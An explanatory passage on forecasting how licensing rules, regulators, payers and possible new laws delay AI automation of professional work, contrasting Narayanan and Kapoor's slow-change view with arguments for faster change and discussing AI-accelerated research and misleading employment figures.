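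Barriers can also slow change when one is unlikely to be removed before another. Medicare is unlikely to pay for AI readings before the FDA authorizes the software, and a hospital has little reason to lobby its state for permission to do work that nobody will pay for. The table shows how much this matters if each barrier has a 25% chance of being removed in any year when removal is possible.

| How the three barriers fall | Chance that all are gone within four years |
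|---|---|
| One after another, at most one a year | 5% |
| Independently | 32% |
| Partly together (a 15% yearly chance that one statute removes all three) | 51% |
| Always together | 68% |

How legal barriers depend on one another can affect a forecast more than a moderate error in the estimated yearly chance that a barrier is removed. A forecaster should ask which body controls each barrier and whether it is waiting for another to act.

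The forecast also depends on when lawmakers start considering a change. If AI is ready in two years and they won't consider one before then, only two of the four years remain, and the chance of clearing three independent barriers falls from 32% to about 8%. But lawmakers don't always wait for proof that AI is ready. Utah, for example, began its prescription pilot partly to obtain that proof.

Finally, a 20% chance that someone finds a way around the barriers if they remain would raise the 32% to about 46%. Whether to include that chance depends on what is being forecast. A patient who shows an X-ray to a chatbot gets an AI reading, but the hospital still pays a radiologist, so this workaround counts in a forecast of AI use, not in one of radiologists' jobs.

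The result is only the chance that automating the work becomes possible, and businesses may still take years to adopt it. For example, few clinics used autonomous eye screening in the first years after the FDA had authorized it and clinics could be paid for using it.

### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have effects as profound as electricity's, but to spread only as fast as human institutions adapt. In a chart of the debate over jobs, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, places them among "the patient" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among "the alarmed".

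In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products with them, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they say that better models don't remove the obstacles at the later stages. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. They also argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation keeps the real bottlenecks in place.

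The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The 2025 figure has nothing to do with the law, but it supports the view that habits slow AI adoption, and it implies that repealing a legal barrier would not bring immediate change.

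*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the argument to lawyers. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people answer debt collection suits with a check-box form. It won a court order protecting the volunteers from New York's rules on unauthorized practice, but an appeals court overturned the order. If courts are slow to exempt volunteers who use a form from these rules, companies can't count on them to exempt AI.

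LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, is a more ambiguous example. Curl and colleagues cite lawsuits against it in four states between 2011 and 2024 as evidence that the rules deter innovation. But LegalZoom paid settlements, changed some practices and stayed in business, so the rules raised its costs without blocking its work.

They also argue that cheaper legal work may not make legal outcomes cheaper. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the judge has twice as much to read. Computers made it easier to search documents, yet large companies reported that their average yearly cost of major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Other causes may explain the rise, but it shows that a faster tool need not reduce spending. Removing a license requirement could likewise produce more legal work without reducing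 the number of lawyers.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework behind the slow view holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, causes a sharp break with the past. Even then, he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) again argued that human and organizational change would set the pace more than AI capability would.

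### The case for fast change

The argument for faster change is that AI makes legal barriers easier to avoid and more expensive to keep.

Self-provision, in which people do work for themselves instead of hiring a professional, needs no change in the law. The share of federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer rose by almost half in the two years after fiscal 2023. One of the two people who wrote the task taxonomy used photographs and Claude to repair household plumbing without calling a plumber. In both examples, people already had the right to do the work themselves but had often lacked the knowledge. Self-provision can't help with work that needs someone else's permission, such as certifying a company's accounts.

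States and countries may also compete for AI businesses. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let national banks charge customers in other states the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota soon lifted its limit on rates, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and other states' limits became much less effective. Licensing is usually different, because a doctor generally needs a license where the patient is. A permissive state can therefore attract AI companies but can't authorize them to treat patients elsewhere. Competition should affect digital work more when customers can easily buy it from abroad, such as tax advice from a chatbot.

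For physical work, competition between jurisdictions puts pressure on legal barriers mainly by example. Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week by early 2026, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* explains that Indian law effectively rules out such a service by requiring a driver in control of the vehicle. Moving to Arizona wouldn't let an Indian company offer driverless rides in India, but years of data from American streets would make the rule harder to defend on safety grounds.

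Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could remove barriers in all 50 states at once, but it is not easy to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version had spared general laws that don't single out AI, so it would probably have blocked Illinois's ban on AI therapy but not the older rule that only licensed doctors may practice medicine. Forecasters should therefore check which kind of law a preemption bill covers before they raise their estimates.

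As AI gets cheaper, legal barriers to using it cost customers more. Suppose a professional charges $100 for a service that AI can provide for $60. A rule that reserves the work for the professional costs each customer $40. If AI's price falls to $5, the rule costs $95, so customers have more reason to complain and companies have more reason to lobby. Further price cuts add little, since a drop from $5 to 50 cents raises the cost of the rule by only $4.50. A high cost doesn't guarantee repeal, because professionals could lose their living and so have more reason to fight than customers, who each lose a little.

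The two sides disagree mainly about whether better AI raises the yearly chance that a barrier will fall, and forecasters can test that. Suppose a forecaster thinks this chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. If the barrier survives three years in which AI could clearly do the work, 5% becomes about twice as likely as 25%. Tracking many rules across many states would give a much clearer answer than tracking one rule.

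### Job losses could bring new barriers

The procedure so far assumes that a barrier doesn't return once it is removed. But lawmakers are also adding barriers, as Rinehart points out, and large job losses would give them a reason to add more. Illinois presented its limits on AI therapy partly as protection for therapists' jobs. Competition from AI could also lead to new licensing rules, as competition from immigrants once did.

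Forecasters can include the chance of new barriers in the same calculation. If a barrier has a 25% yearly chance of removal, and lawmakers have a 10% yearly chance of restoring it after that, the chance that the work is legal in four years is 59%, compared with 68% if the barrier could not return. In the long run, the work would be legal about 71% of the time. Companies might also invest less in a service that a legislature could ban again.

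Professions with a licensing board, a trade association and a respected safety argument are best placed to win new protection. Programmers and illustrators have no licensing board and are more dispersed, so they may lose work without gaining protection. New barriers could therefore widen the gap between protected and unprotected jobs.

### AI research can advance while regulated services wait

Few of these rules apply to work that a company does for itself. An AI company does not need a license to have its models write code, design experiments or analyze results. It does not need an insurer to pay for each task, and it bears most of the cost of a failed experiment itself. Statisticians, whose work resembles much of this research, do not need a license either. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect AI to be able to assist with most of a senior statistician's tasks within a few years.

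AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and some insiders expect it to automate the rest of the research process. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated end to end. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he sees the work closely but also has an interest in how people view it. Anthropic says that AI able to design its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

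If AI speeds up AI research, the first step of the forecasting procedure, in which AI becomes able to do a task, gets shorter, but the other steps may not. Suppose AI would have mastered a task in six years, and the legal barriers to using it will fall in eight. If faster research brings the capability in two years instead, AI still can't legally do the work until year eight, so the gap between capability and legal permission grows from two years to six.

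Other internal work has more legal limits than research does. A company may use AI to draft its contracts, plan its marketing and prepare its accounts without anyone's permission. But in India, for example, only a chartered accountant can certify the accounts. Automation is therefore likely to spread quickly through a company's internal work and more slowly where the results go to a regulator, a court or the public.

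The law may also come to restrict AI research itself. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as part of a deal with China, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Under such a limit, a forecaster would have to push back the date when AI becomes capable of the work as well as the date when the law allows its use.

### Why employment figures can mislead

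In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly. Thompson had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures support the claim about the labor market, but they are weak evidence of what AI could do. Employment can stay high where demand grows, as in the earlier radiology example, or where a statute requires a person even if AI could do all of the work.

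National averages can also hide changes within an occupation. Wages in AI-exposed sectors had risen 16.7% since the fall of 2022, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas figures that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite, while employment of workers under 25 in those sectors lagged behind the wider economy.

Some AI work never appears in employment data. For example, a person who writes a will with a chatbot neither hires nor dismisses a lawyer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading AI company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems that don't appear on a payroll. It also warns that AI research could speed up dramatically without most of the public or policymakers noticing.

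Falling employment can lead forecasters to overestimate how much work AI has automated. Researchers could not show that AI caused the job losses in the copyright industries, and a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway because of weak sales.

A better way to measure capability is to test it directly, by giving AI and licensed professionals the same cases and having experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. If AI does as well as the professionals, and employment in that work holds steady where the law requires a person but falls where it doesn't, then the law is probably what is keeping people in the job.
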